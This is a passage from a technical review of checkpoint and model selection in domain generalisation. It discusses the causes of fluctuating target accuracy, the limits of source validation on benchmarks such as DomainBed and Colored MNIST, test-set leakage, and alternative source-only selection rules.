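None of these comparisons directly measures noise within a run. A more direct test is to copy one checkpoint several times and continue training each copy with a different order of batches. If the copies soon differ in target accuracy but remain similar in source accuracy, batch noise alone can cause swings.

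### Features that change with the augmentation

Cho and colleagues propose a more specific cause of the swings in single-source training. They argue that a model distorts features it learned from earlier kinds of augmented image as it adapts to the latest kind. Target accuracy then depends on whether the current features happen to suit the target. They present this as the main cause, but call it a hypothesis and accept that the seed and the order of the data also contribute.

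The augmented images can be very different from the originals. Cho and colleagues found that the distance between MNIST and augmented copies of it grew with the strength and variety of the augmentation, and often exceeded the distance from MNIST to USPS, the nearest target. Training on such images therefore resembles training through a series of domain shifts.

Their evidence about features comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same images. Suppose each network turns n images into n lists of feature values, and let X and Z be the resulting matrices, with the mean of each feature subtracted. The linear form of CKA is

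‖ZᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 when the two representations match apart from a rotation and a change of scale. Cho and colleagues trained a small network on augmented MNIST digits and compared its layers at several epochs with the layers it had at the start. The later layers became less and less similar to their starting state. When they added their regulariser, PEER, which ties the network to an average of its own earlier weights, the layers stayed more similar and target accuracy also fluctuated less.

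That result shows that smaller feature changes and smaller swings occur together, not that one causes the other. PEER restrains the whole network, so we would expect it to reduce both even if neither affected the other. Comparing each epoch with the starting state also measures accumulated change, including change from useful learning, so a network that improved steadily on every target could drift just as far from its start.

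Another problem is that the similarities were computed on MNIST, the source. In the linear example, w₂ could move from 0.4 to 0.6 while barely changing the outputs for source examples, so a similarity score computed on those outputs would stay close to 1 while target accuracy halved. A more relevant test would measure similarity between neighbouring checkpoints on target images and compare it with the change in target accuracy at each step.

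Other results suggest that changing augmentation can't be the only cause. ERM's target accuracy on Digits fluctuated even without the added augmentation. In a test without domain shift, Jordan reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 87.5 per cent in two ways. Removing augmentation led to 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing 80 per cent of the training data. So augmentation can steady training as well as unsettle it, perhaps depending on whether its settings stay fixed.

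If the hypothesis is right, target accuracy should jump soon after the augmentation settings change, and accuracy on images made with the old settings should fall. Cho and colleagues' method changes the settings every ten epochs, and they record target accuracy at the same interval. Readings that far apart can't show whether the jumps come at the changes or between them.

### Steep loss surfaces

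Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) argue in *SWAD* that models at flat minima of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights, do better on unseen domains than models at sharp ones. A minimum is *flat* if the loss rises slowly around it and *sharp* if it rises steeply.

A model with one weight shows why a small step can raise the loss more on the target than on the source. Let the source loss be ½hw², where h measures how sharply the curve bends, and suppose domain shift moves the minimum from 0 to 1, so the target loss is ½h(w − 1)². Training has reached w = 0 and takes a small step in either direction.

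| Step | Change in source loss | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| to w = 0.1 | +0.005h | −0.095h |
| to w = −0.1 | +0.005h | +0.105h |

The target loss changes about twenty times as much as the source loss, because w = 0 is at the bottom of the source curve but on a slope of the target curve. All the changes are proportional to h, so a flatter surface would have smaller swings.

Cha and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. They define a robust source loss, which is the worst source loss at any weights within a distance γ of the current ones. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with high probability

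target loss < robust source loss + (1/2I) Σᵢ Div(Dᵢ, T) + a term that depends on sample size and γ,

where I is the number of source domains, Dᵢ is the i-th of them and T is the target. Div is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains assign to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The bound is of little use when domains are easy to tell apart. If every target image is a sketch and no source image is, Div is 2 for each source domain and the middle term is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the target loss is below some number greater than 1, which is true of every model. Even where the bound is informative, a checkpoint with a smaller bound can have a higher target loss than another checkpoint.

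Their experiments are more persuasive. They took the weights of an ERM run on PACS at steps 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 and computed the loss at many points on the plane through them. The three sets of weights lay near the edge of a flat region of the training loss, and their average lay nearer the middle on both the training and test surfaces. The accuracy of a model near the edge could easily swing, since a step outwards raises the loss much more than a step inwards.

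Training that seeks flat minima directly has had mixed results. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) adjusts the weights to reduce the highest loss among nearby weights. In a comparison on PACS by Cha and colleagues, SAM raised accuracy on held-out source images from 96.6 to 97.4 per cent, but target accuracy rose only from 85.3 to 85.5, which was not significant. Over five benchmarks, SAM averaged 64.5 per cent against a published ERM figure of 63.3. The team's own ERM runs, which trained longer on DomainNet, averaged 64.2. On TerraIncognita, SAM scored 43.3, below the 47.8 from those runs.

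*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that sharpness is a poor predictor of accuracy more generally. It tested twelve definitions of sharpness in a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, where comparisons across subgroups of models gave correlations of only 0.30 and −0.36. Some of the definitions correct for the scale of the weights, because multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten often leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper also compared sharpness with errors in 50 language models, including errors on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat simple word-matching. Sharpness tended to reflect the learning rate even where that did not help predict accuracy.

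The dispute continued with *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024), which derives a new bound on target error and concludes that sharpness does harm generalisation. Like the earlier theorem, such a bound can hold even when sharpness ranks individual models badly. The critics examined whether sharp models are less accurate, but a model with ordinary average accuracy could still have unusually large swings. Their results therefore count against choosing checkpoints by sharpness more than against sharpness as a cause of fluctuation.

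In the linear example, the source loss is almost perfectly flat along w₂, but changes in w₂ ruin target accuracy. No measure of sharpness computed on source data would reveal this. A small step does harm when the target loss is steep, so flatness of the source loss is a useful guide only if the source and target losses have similar shapes.

An experimenter could check for this cause by moving a checkpoint's weights in random directions, each time by the distance to the next checkpoint. If target accuracy then varies as much as it does during training, it is sensitive to weight changes in most directions. If it hardly varies, the swings depend on the particular directions in which training moves the weights.

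### Shortcuts that grow during training

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts in text classifiers under *provenance shift*, a change in how labels relate to the origin of the data. For example, most of one hospital's notes may mention drug abuse because its patients were selected for it. A model can then learn to recognise the hospital's writing style and predict the label from that.

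The training data was arranged so that about 20 per cent of texts from one origin had a positive label, compared with about 80 per cent from the other. The shifted test set had the two rates swapped. A model that used only origin would score 80 per cent on data like the training set and 20 per cent on the shifted set. Performance was measured by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of origin and label that the model handles worst.

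With ERM, worst-group accuracy on familiar data was high early in training. On the shifted data, it rose slowly or fell as training went on, and it stayed far below its level on familiar data, so even oracle selection could not find a satisfactory checkpoint. Such a run may have little selection regret because every checkpoint is poor.

A small change to the linear example reproduces the decline. Suppose x₂ = 0.1y in the source, so that x₂ weakly predicts the label. Every source example now pushes w₂ upwards, because a larger w₂ reduces the source loss. Once w₂ passes 0.5, target accuracy falls to 50 per cent and stays there as training continues.

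Removing the link between origin and label helped more consistently than elaborate training methods did. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the shifted data and its spread over five seeds.

| Training | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Hospital mortality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| Discarding texts to balance labels across origins | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.05 |

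The spread shows that seeds still mattered, so noise can be present alongside a shortcut. The experiment also differs from domain generalisation because both origins appear in training and only their relation to the label changes. A similar decline on a new camera location is plausible, but these results don't demonstrate one. A developer who suspects a shortcut should look for a downward trend across many checkpoints, or a gap that no checkpoint closes, and check whether balancing the source data removes the trend or gap.

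### Causes that act together

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they concern different parts of the same process. Let Δw be the change in weights between two checkpoints, and let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the source and target losses. For small changes,

change in source loss ≈ g_S · Δw, and change in target loss ≈ g_T · Δw.

Underspecification means that the gradient of the source loss, g_S, can be close to zero in directions where the gradient of the target loss, g_T, is large. A weight update Δw in one of these directions can change the target loss while barely changing the source loss. The curvature of the target loss determines how quickly g_T grows as the weights move. Batch noise and changing augmentation alter Δw at each step, so target accuracy can swing. If the model is also learning a shortcut, Δw has a persistent direction, and target accuracy can trend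 downward as it swings.

Separating the causes would require starting several training runs from the same checkpoint, after source accuracy has levelled off, and varying one thing at a time.

| What to vary | Result | Cause it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the batches, with augmentation settings fixed | Copies diverge on the target but not on the source | Batch noise |
| Fixed or changing augmentation settings, with the same batches | Only copies with changing settings swing widely | Feature distortion |
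| Random weight changes of the same size as in training | Target accuracy swings as much as in training | A steep target surface |
| Extra source images with backgrounds or styles that were missing | Swings shrink while source accuracy stays the same | Underspecification |
| Balance of labels across source domains | A steady decline stops | Shortcut learning |

More than one row could be positive. For example, batch noise can make copies diverge on the target but not the source only if the source data leave some directions unconstrained.

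Weight averaging would not help to tell the causes apart. Cho and colleagues consider its steadying effect consistent with feature distortion, while Cha and colleagues attribute its benefits to flatter minima. Arpit and colleagues object that flat minima less readily explain why combining the predictions of separate models also helps. But an average of many checkpoints moves less at each step than the current weights do, whatever is changing them, so smaller swings are expected under all of these accounts. Lowering the learning rate is uninformative for the same reason.

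## Why accuracy on the source domains picks poor checkpoints

Source validation is the usual way to choose a checkpoint because it needs no data from the target domain. It works only if checkpoints with higher source accuracy also tend to have higher target accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated model selection as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights, and they considered a training method incomplete without a way to select its hyperparameters.

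### Three criteria and their assumptions

DomainBed's three selection criteria rest on different assumptions. Source validation assumes that source and target examples follow similar distributions.

*Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* is meant to imitate the move to a new domain. For each hyperparameter setting, the experimenter trains one model per source domain, leaving that domain out of training and measuring accuracy on it. The experimenter then uses the setting with the best average accuracy to train a final model on all the source domains. This assumes that the source domains and the target come from one population of domains. For the biologist, L38 would have to be an ordinary member of the same population of camera sites as her pilot locations. Even if it is, average accuracy over three locations is a rough estimate of accuracy on a fourth, and each trial model is trained on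 one location fewer than the final model.

In DomainBed, oracle selection uses the target labels only once per hyperparameter setting, twenty times in all, to score the final checkpoint of each run. It can't select an earlier checkpoint, so its score can be too low as well as too high.

The table shows ERM's target accuracy under each criterion in the 2020 experiments. DomainBed also includes Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, two artificial datasets of handwritten digits.

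| Benchmark | Source validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Most of the oracle's advantage over source validation comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita. On the other five benchmarks, the advantage averages only 0.4 points. Colored MNIST also accounts for most of leave-one-domain-out's deficit relative to source validation, which averages 0.8 points on the other six benchmarks.

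Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on a left-out source domain did no better than source validation in a recent test. Liu and colleagues trained 216 extra models, each on two domains of OfficeHome or TerraIncognita, and used the omitted domains to choose checkpoints for ERM and for VREx, which penalises differences in loss between source domains. With the hyperparameters fixed, mean target accuracy was 0.03 to 0.6 points lower than with source validation in all four combinations of method and dataset.

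### More checkpoints than the validation set can separate

Suppose the validation set has 2,000 images and a checkpoint classifies 95 per cent of them correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0049,

or about half a percentage point. The paired standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is smaller, about 0.3 points if 40 of the 2,000 images change between right and wrong. A lead of 0.2 points is still well within sampling error, and halving the error would take four times as many images.

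Many runs have leads that small. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, 3.9 of a run's 51 checkpoints were within half a point of the best source accuracy (counting the best itself) and 9.7 were within one point. On PACS the figures were 5.2 and 14.2. Which checkpoint in such a group comes first depends partly on which images happened to be in the validation set. A developer can check how much by resampling the validation images with replacement a few hundred times and counting how often the same checkpoint comes first.

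Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how misleading measured source accuracy can be. With T checkpoints and n validation images divided equally among the source domains, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that every measured accuracy lies within

r = 100 √(log(2T/α) / 2n)

percentage points of its true value. The proof requires that the validation images played no part in producing the checkpoints. For T = 51, n = 2,000 and α = 0.05, r is 4.4 points. The checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy could then fall short of the truly best one by up to 2r, or 8.7 points, on the source. The actual shortfall is usually much smaller, since the bound makes no use of the fact that accuracies near 95 per cent vary less than accuracies near 50.

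Ties are a problem because checkpoints with the same source accuracy can be several points apart on the target when the source data don't determine some of the model's weights. A larger validation set from the source domains can't reveal that difference.

### Weak ordering among the best checkpoints

Even with enough images to break every tie, source validation would help only if checkpoints with higher source accuracy usually had higher target accuracy too. Liu and colleagues measured this in runs with at least three checkpoints within half a point of the run's best source accuracy, comparing only those checkpoints.

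| Benchmark | Runs | Mean Spearman correlation of source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 104 | −0.05 |
| PACS | 128 | 0.14 |
| TerraIncognita | 74 | 0.07 |

These correlations are lower than the ones Arpit and colleagues found over whole runs on the same benchmarks. Some of the drop is expected, because sampling error alone can reorder source accuracies that lie within half a point of each other. But a developer has only the measured accuracies, and the order of the highest ones in a run is almost useless for choosing a checkpoint.

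Source accuracy can also be a poor guide to which of several separate runs is best, as Arpit and colleagues found on PACS and TerraIncognita. In the DomainBed results for TerraIncognita, oracle selection picked runs that scored 5.5 points higher on the target than the models chosen by source validation, even though it was limited to final checkpoints. Luck with particular images is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected on one part of the target images and computed the score on another. On VLCS and DomainNet, the gap is only 0.4 points.

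### When the wrong cue works in every source domain

In the failures so far, source accuracy carries too little information to identify a good checkpoint. It can also favor checkpoints that do worse on unseen domains, as it does on Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right 75 per cent of the time in any domain. Each digit has one of two colours. Colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in the first domain, 80 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. If the third is the target, the expected accuracies are as follows.

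| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source mean | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

Source validation selects the colour classifier because it scores ten points higher than the alternative on the source domains, but it scores 65 points lower on the target. Using both cues doesn't help. When they disagree, colour is more likely to be right on the source, so the most accurate source classifier always follows colour. Adding validation images would only make source validation more likely to select the wrong classifier.

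DomainBed hides each of the three domains in turn. When it hides one of the other two, colour matches the label in only about half of the remaining source images, so the most accurate source classifier relies on shape. Target accuracies should therefore be about 75, 75 and 10, with a mean of 53.3. ERM scored 52.0 under source validation, close to that prediction.

The other methods did no better under source validation, with all nine scoring between 51.5 and 52.0. One of them was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset. IRM is meant to find features for which the same classifier is best in every source domain, which should exclude colour. Under oracle selection it scored 70.2, not far below the 75 achievable from shape alone. The random search had evidently produced models that relied much less on colour, but source validation did not select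 them because ignoring colour lowers source accuracy.

The selection criterion even changed which method scored higher. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM scored 66.0 to ERM's 67.0 under source validation, but 69.2 to ERM's 68.9 under the oracle.

ERM's 34.2 under leave-one-domain-out probably has a related cause. When the hidden domain is the one where colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time, the sources are the 80 per cent and 10 per cent domains, and cross-validation trains on one and tests on the other. A model that learns the colour rule in the 80 per cent domain is right 10 per cent of the time in the other, and a model that learns the opposite rule in the 10 per cent domain is right 20 per cent of the time in the other. A model that has learned nothing is right about 50 per cent of the time, so cross-validation selects hyperparameters that barely train the network. The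 same happens when the 80 per cent domain is hidden. When the 10 per cent domain is hidden, cross-validation favours the colour rule, which is right only 10 per cent of the time on the target. Target accuracies of 50, 50 and 10 would average 36.7, close to ERM's 34.2.

Colored MNIST is artificial, and its designers built in the reversal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in their other datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its true label. A milder version can still arise in practice. If coyotes passed the biologist's pilot cameras mostly at night and bobcats mostly by day, a model could do well at every source location by telling dark photographs from light ones. She would not see this in her validation results unless she looked separately at coyotes by day and bobcats by night.

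### No rule is best for every target

No rule that uses only the source data, however well it uses them, can pick the right checkpoint for every target. Liu and colleagues prove this with one photograph that is labelled "coyote" in one target and "bobcat" in another. Their proof also limits rules that choose at random. Because the source data are the same in both cases, a rule that picks a correct checkpoint for the first target with probability p can do so for the second with probability at most 1 − p. The rule therefore succeeds at most half the time on at least one of the two targets.

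A similar argument applies to realistic targets, which contain more than one image. If two checkpoints give different predictions for 12 per cent of the photographs from L38, either one could be more accurate there by up to 12 points, depending on the true labels of those photographs. If their predictions differ for only 1 per cent, the choice between them hardly matters. We cannot tell from the source data how often their predictions differ on L38 or which checkpoint is more accurate there.

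Selection can still work where source and target are related, and Liu and colleagues describe one sufficient condition. Let uᵢ be the true source accuracy of checkpoint i and vᵢ its target accuracy, and write

vᵢ = ψ(uᵢ) + εᵢ,

where ψ is a function that always rises with source accuracy and εᵢ is whatever remains for that checkpoint. Let ω be the largest difference in ε between any two checkpoints of the run. If checkpoint i is better than j on the source, then

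vᵢ − vⱼ = ψ(uᵢ) − ψ(uⱼ) + εᵢ − εⱼ ≥ ψ(uᵢ) − ψ(uⱼ) − ω.

So if ψ(uᵢ) − ψ(uⱼ) is greater than ω, i is certainly better than j on the target too. The assumption is that ω is small, since the equation alone fits any set of accuracies if the remainders are large enough.

Suppose each point of source accuracy adds two points of target accuracy, and ω is 6 points. A source lead of more than three points then guarantees better target accuracy. A lead of half a point adds only one point on the target, which differences in the remainders can easily outweigh. Source accuracy can therefore separate an early checkpoint from a late one and still fail to rank the late ones correctly. But the biologist can't use this condition as a test, because estimating ω requires target labels.

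### Where source accuracy is a good guide

Source accuracy often differs widely between network architectures, and the usual advice to prefer the more accurate model works fairly well for choosing between them. Sivaprasad and colleagues trained five architectures on PACS with the same optimiser and augmentation. Mean target accuracy ranged from 73.3 per cent for AlexNet (2012) to 89.0 per cent for Inception-ResNet. They concluded that networks that did better on ImageNet's ordinary test also did better on unseen domains, and that ImageNet performance mattered more than the number of parameters. There are exceptions, such as the ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 models that had almost equal source accuracy on PACS but differed by six points in target accuracy.

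The most favourable evidence for choosing checkpoints by source validation comes from Sivaprasad and colleagues. When they withheld a different domain for each class, source validation came within 0.3 points of the oracle. That test was unusually favourable because the training and validation images included every image style in the target set, though not for every class. When they withheld a whole domain, the gap to the oracle averaged 2.3 points, and they concluded that validation accuracy doesn't guarantee performance on an unseen domain.

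Even so, the checkpoints chosen by source validation beat the worst late checkpoints, by margins ranging from 2 points on cartoons to 18 on sketches. Picking a late checkpoint at random would be riskier, though neither method would reliably find the best one.

Across many models, source and target accuracy often rise together so regularly that researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the target sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which the pattern fails. They found groups, some containing more than half of the target set, on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. This challenges the idea, which the overall pattern seems to support, that cues like the colours in Colored MNIST are rare in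 real data.

An invented example shows how an average can conceal this. Four-fifths of the target photographs come from daytime and one-fifth from night.

| Model | Source accuracy | Day | Night | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68.0% |
| B | 90% | 82% | 40% | 73.6% |

Model B is more accurate than model A on the source and on the target as a whole, but 20 points less accurate at night. A biologist who studies nocturnal animals should install A, but she couldn't learn that from either overall accuracy. A search through enough subsets will turn up some reversals by chance, so a reversal is convincing only if it also holds for models that weren't used in the search. Even so, a strong overall correlation doesn't show that source validation is safe for every kind of image in the target.

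### Choosing on the test set

For a developer, the gap between oracle selection and source validation is selection regret. In a published comparison, it is also how much a score rises if the researchers chose the model on the test set, a form of *test-data leakage*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that researchers label oracle results as such and never compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

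Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this leak in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They point out that DomainBed's rules don't fully prevent it, because researchers can narrow the range of hyperparameters after seeing target results and then run the official protocol within that range. Their experiments used DomainNet and NICO++, a set of 88,866 photographs of 60 classes in six contexts such as grass or water. They trained on three domains and tested on the other three. They then compared the highest test accuracy over all hyperparameter settings (the oracle) with the test accuracy of the setting selected by source validation accuracy. They also required the oracle to use one setting for several target domains together.

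| Target domains | Gain in points, each target separately | Gain in points, one setting for all three |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Gains of this size matter because, under source validation, no method in the 2020 DomainBed comparison beat ERM by as much as one point on average. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test set and took the ERM baseline from a table could report an improvement that came entirely from model selection. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several target domains, because settings that happen to suit one target are less likely to suit them all.

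Yu and colleagues also describe a leak of information about the target domains that has nothing to do with selection. Most of these experiments start from networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which resemble some of the target domains. On OfficeHome, retraining only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9 per cent target accuracy, against 65.5 for retraining all of it, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from ImageNet rather than the source domains. When they switched to pretraining without labels and used two target domains at a time where the dataset allowed it, the ranking of ten methods changed considerably. With a ResNet-50, Fishr fell from third to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second. Because they made both changes at once, the new ranking doesn't show how much the extra target domains contributed.

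Selecting on the test set can do more harm when the training and test data differ systematically. In *What Does LOL Measure?*, Srinivasan (2026) studied models that brighten photographs taken in poor light. These models are usually scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB), which rises as the squared difference between the output and a well-lit reference photograph falls. The test set of the LOLv2-Real benchmark consists of images 690 to 789, the last block of the collection rather than a random sample. Its reference photographs are 14 per cent darker than those in the training set, although Srinivasan found no comparable difference in the dark input images.

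Srinivasan trained a small network from scratch for 20,000 steps, held out 50 training pairs for validation, and scored the model every 1,000 steps. In two runs on LOLv2-Real, choosing the checkpoint by test score instead of validation score raised the test score by 0.92 and 2.03 dB. For a single image, those gains mean 19 and 37 per cent less squared error. In three runs on LOL-v1, an older benchmark whose test references have the same brightness as its training references, the gain was only 0.08 to 0.16 dB.

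The difference comes from which checkpoints were selected. On LOLv2-Real, selecting on validation scores gave step 10,000 in one run and step 11,000 in the other, while selecting on test scores gave step 2,000 both times. At step 2,000 the network still produced images that were too dark, and its validation score was about 3 dB below the best, but its dark output happened to match the darker test references. Releasing that checkpoint would have given users with ordinary photographs an undertrained model, despite its excellent published score.

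Srinivasan acknowledges that five runs of one small network can't show how common such large gains are. But three leading methods, HVI-CIDNet, Retinexformer and IAT, do use the test split for validation in their public training configurations.

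## Selection rules that use only source data

A developer with only source data can choose the model with the highest source accuracy, change which source examples are used for validation, or compute a measure other than accuracy. No source-only rule is right for every target, so each of these rules relies on an assumption about how the target resembles the sources.

### Holding out a whole source domain

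Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation works for choosing checkpoints as well as hyperparameters. The biologist saves checkpoints of her trial models at the same steps as in her main run. At each step, she averages the trial models' accuracies, measuring each model on the location left out of its training. She installs the main run's checkpoint from the step with the highest average. With three pilot locations, this takes three extra training runs for each hyperparameter setting.

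Only the step number carries over from the trial runs to the main run. If accuracy on unseen locations rises and then declines at about the same time in every run, the average will show when to stop. But a jump caused by the order of the batches in one run can't be expected at the same step in another, so the procedure can neither find it nor avoid it. That may be why the procedure was no more accurate than source validation in the test by Liu and colleagues. It did select checkpoints with better probabilities. For ERM on TerraIncognita, the mean negative log-likelihood on the target (defined below), which is high when a model gives the true class a low probability, fell from 2.49 to 2.20.

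A version that needs less computation sets one source domain aside permanently and uses it only for validation. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tried this on hospital data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. To predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, they trained on patients from three regions of the United States, validated on patients whose hospital had no recorded region, and tested on patients from the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on two American collections, validated on a third, and tested on the only collection from outside the United States.

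They also made the mortality task harder by adding a false clue to each record, a copy of the outcome that was sometimes reversed. The clue was right half the time in the validation domain and 10 per cent of the time in the South. In the training regions, its average accuracy was 90, 70 or 50 per cent.

The table shows ERM's results on the test domain, averaged over five hyperparameter searches, using the best of ten settings from each. The metric is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.

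| Task | Validation on the training domains | Validation on a separate domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality, unmodified | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| Mortality, clue 90% right in training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| Mortality, clue 70% right in training | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Mortality, clue 50% right in training | 0.865 | 0.865 |

The separate validation domain helped only with the strongest false clue. Models that relied on the clue did badly there, where the clue was worthless, so the search avoided them. But Zhang and colleagues had deliberately placed the validation domain between the training and test domains, which a developer who doesn't know the target can't do. On the unmodified data, the small differences all favoured validation on the training domains. The mortality comparison is weak evidence about domain shift, though,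 because ERM did as well in the South as a model trained there.

The comparison also doesn't account for the training data lost by holding out a separate domain for validation. Both columns come from models trained on the same domains, but a developer who validates on the training domains could also train on the separate one. A biologist with three pilot locations who held one out would lose a third of her training backgrounds.

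### Shifting the validation set on purpose

A developer who can't set aside a whole domain for validation can instead alter the validation images, for example by darkening or blurring them, and choose the checkpoint that performs best on them. Another option is mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Lu and colleagues that uses mixup to build a shifted validation set.

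Validation on altered source images relies on the alteration resembling the shift to the target. Darkened photographs may show which checkpoints will fail at night, but not which ones depend on the backgrounds at the pilot locations. The alteration must also be absent from training, or the validation set will contain a kind of image the model has already learned to handle.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, change which images the validation set contains without altering the images themselves. They first train a network G to extract features from each image. A second network predicts the domain from these features and the image's class label. Because the second network already has the label, G's features need to capture whatever else distinguishes the domains, such as the background.

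One selection rule builds a new validation set by pairing each validation image with the image of a different class whose features are most similar. For example, a coyote on a bare hillside would be paired with a bobcat on a similar hillside. The background no longer helps to tell the two animals apart, so a checkpoint that relies on it loses accuracy on this set.

If G captured only colour, the pairing could make validation select the right classifier on Colored MNIST, where the colours are reversed in the target. Ordinary validation selects the colour classifier, which scores 85 per cent against the shape classifier's 75. After pairing, each colour is split evenly between the two labels, so the colour classifier drops to 50 per cent. The shape classifier stays at 75, and validation selects it.

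Li and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 71.2 per cent over the three target domains of Colored MNIST, compared with 52.0 per cent for ERM in DomainBed. They paired the training batches in the same way, so better selection accounts for only part of that gain.

G can detect only cues whose relation to the label differs between the source domains. Suppose coyotes passed every pilot camera mostly at night, in the same proportion at each camera. Given the label, darkness would then provide the second network with no further information about the domain, and G could leave it out. The new validation set would favour checkpoints that use darkness as a cue, just as the old one did.

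### Accuracy minus variation

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, keep the ordinary validation set but subtract a penalty from each model's accuracy. They choose the model with the highest value of

A − r₀V,

where A is source validation accuracy and V measures how much the model's features differ between source domains. Let φ₁ to φ_d be the features that the model computes just before its output layer. Then

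V = (1/d) Σᵢ max TV(P(φᵢ | y, e), P(φᵢ | y, e′)),

where the maximum is over all classes y and all pairs of source domains e and e′. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the area between two probability curves. It is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when they don't overlap.

The weight r₀ is the standard deviation of A divided by the standard deviation of V, both computed over the models within ten points of the best validation accuracy. One standard deviation of variation therefore lowers the score as much as one standard deviation of accuracy raises it. If the standard deviations are 1.5 points for A and 0.05 for V, r₀ is 30. A model with 95 per cent accuracy and a variation of 0.40 then scores 95 − 30 × 0.40 = 83. A model with 94 per cent accuracy and a variation of 0.30 scores 94 − 30 × 0.30 = 85, so the rule selects the second model.

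The theory behind the rule assumes that if a feature helps separate the classes and varies little between the source domains, it will also vary little on the target. Under this assumption, Ye and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst loss over all domains and the worst loss over the source domains shrinks to zero as the variation does. They checked the assumption on about two million features from models trained on OfficeHome. The informative features behaved as assumed, although many features that were useless for classification were steady across the sources and varied on the target.

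The proof uses a stricter measure of variation than the rule does. It considers every weighted sum of the features, because domains can differ even when each feature has the same distribution in all of them. For example, two features might each equal +1 or −1 equally often within a class, but always match in one domain and always have opposite signs in another. Each feature has the same distribution in both domains, so V is 0, but their sum is 2 or −2 in the first domain and always 0 in the second.

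Ye and colleagues trained 200 models for each hidden domain, varying the method, the hyperparameters and the number of epochs. The table shows the mean target accuracy of the selected models.

| Benchmark | Highest source accuracy | Accuracy minus variation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91 | 86.57 |
| OfficeHome | 67.09 | 68.09 |
| VLCS | 75.69 | 76.32 |

The penalty led to a better model for nine of the twelve targets, the same model for two, and a worse one for OfficeHome's clipart. Much of the gain came from art, which improved by 3.5 points on PACS and 3.9 on OfficeHome. The other three OfficeHome targets hardly changed on average. Each figure depends on a single choice of model per target, so luck could explain part of the gain.

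These models came from many different runs. Checkpoints from one run have similar features, and V may not separate them as well. The rule also works less well when a cue is almost equally predictive in every source domain. On Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one source domain and 80 per cent in the other, so a feature that encodes colour has a variation of only 0.1. The colour classifier is ten points more accurate on the source domains, so the rule would select the shape classifier only if r₀ exceeded 100. If these were the only two candidates, r₀ would be exactly 100 and their scores would tie.

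### Calibration and the untrained network

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that of all the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are correct. To measure departures from this, one sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error,

Σ_b (n_b/n) |acc_b − conf_b|,

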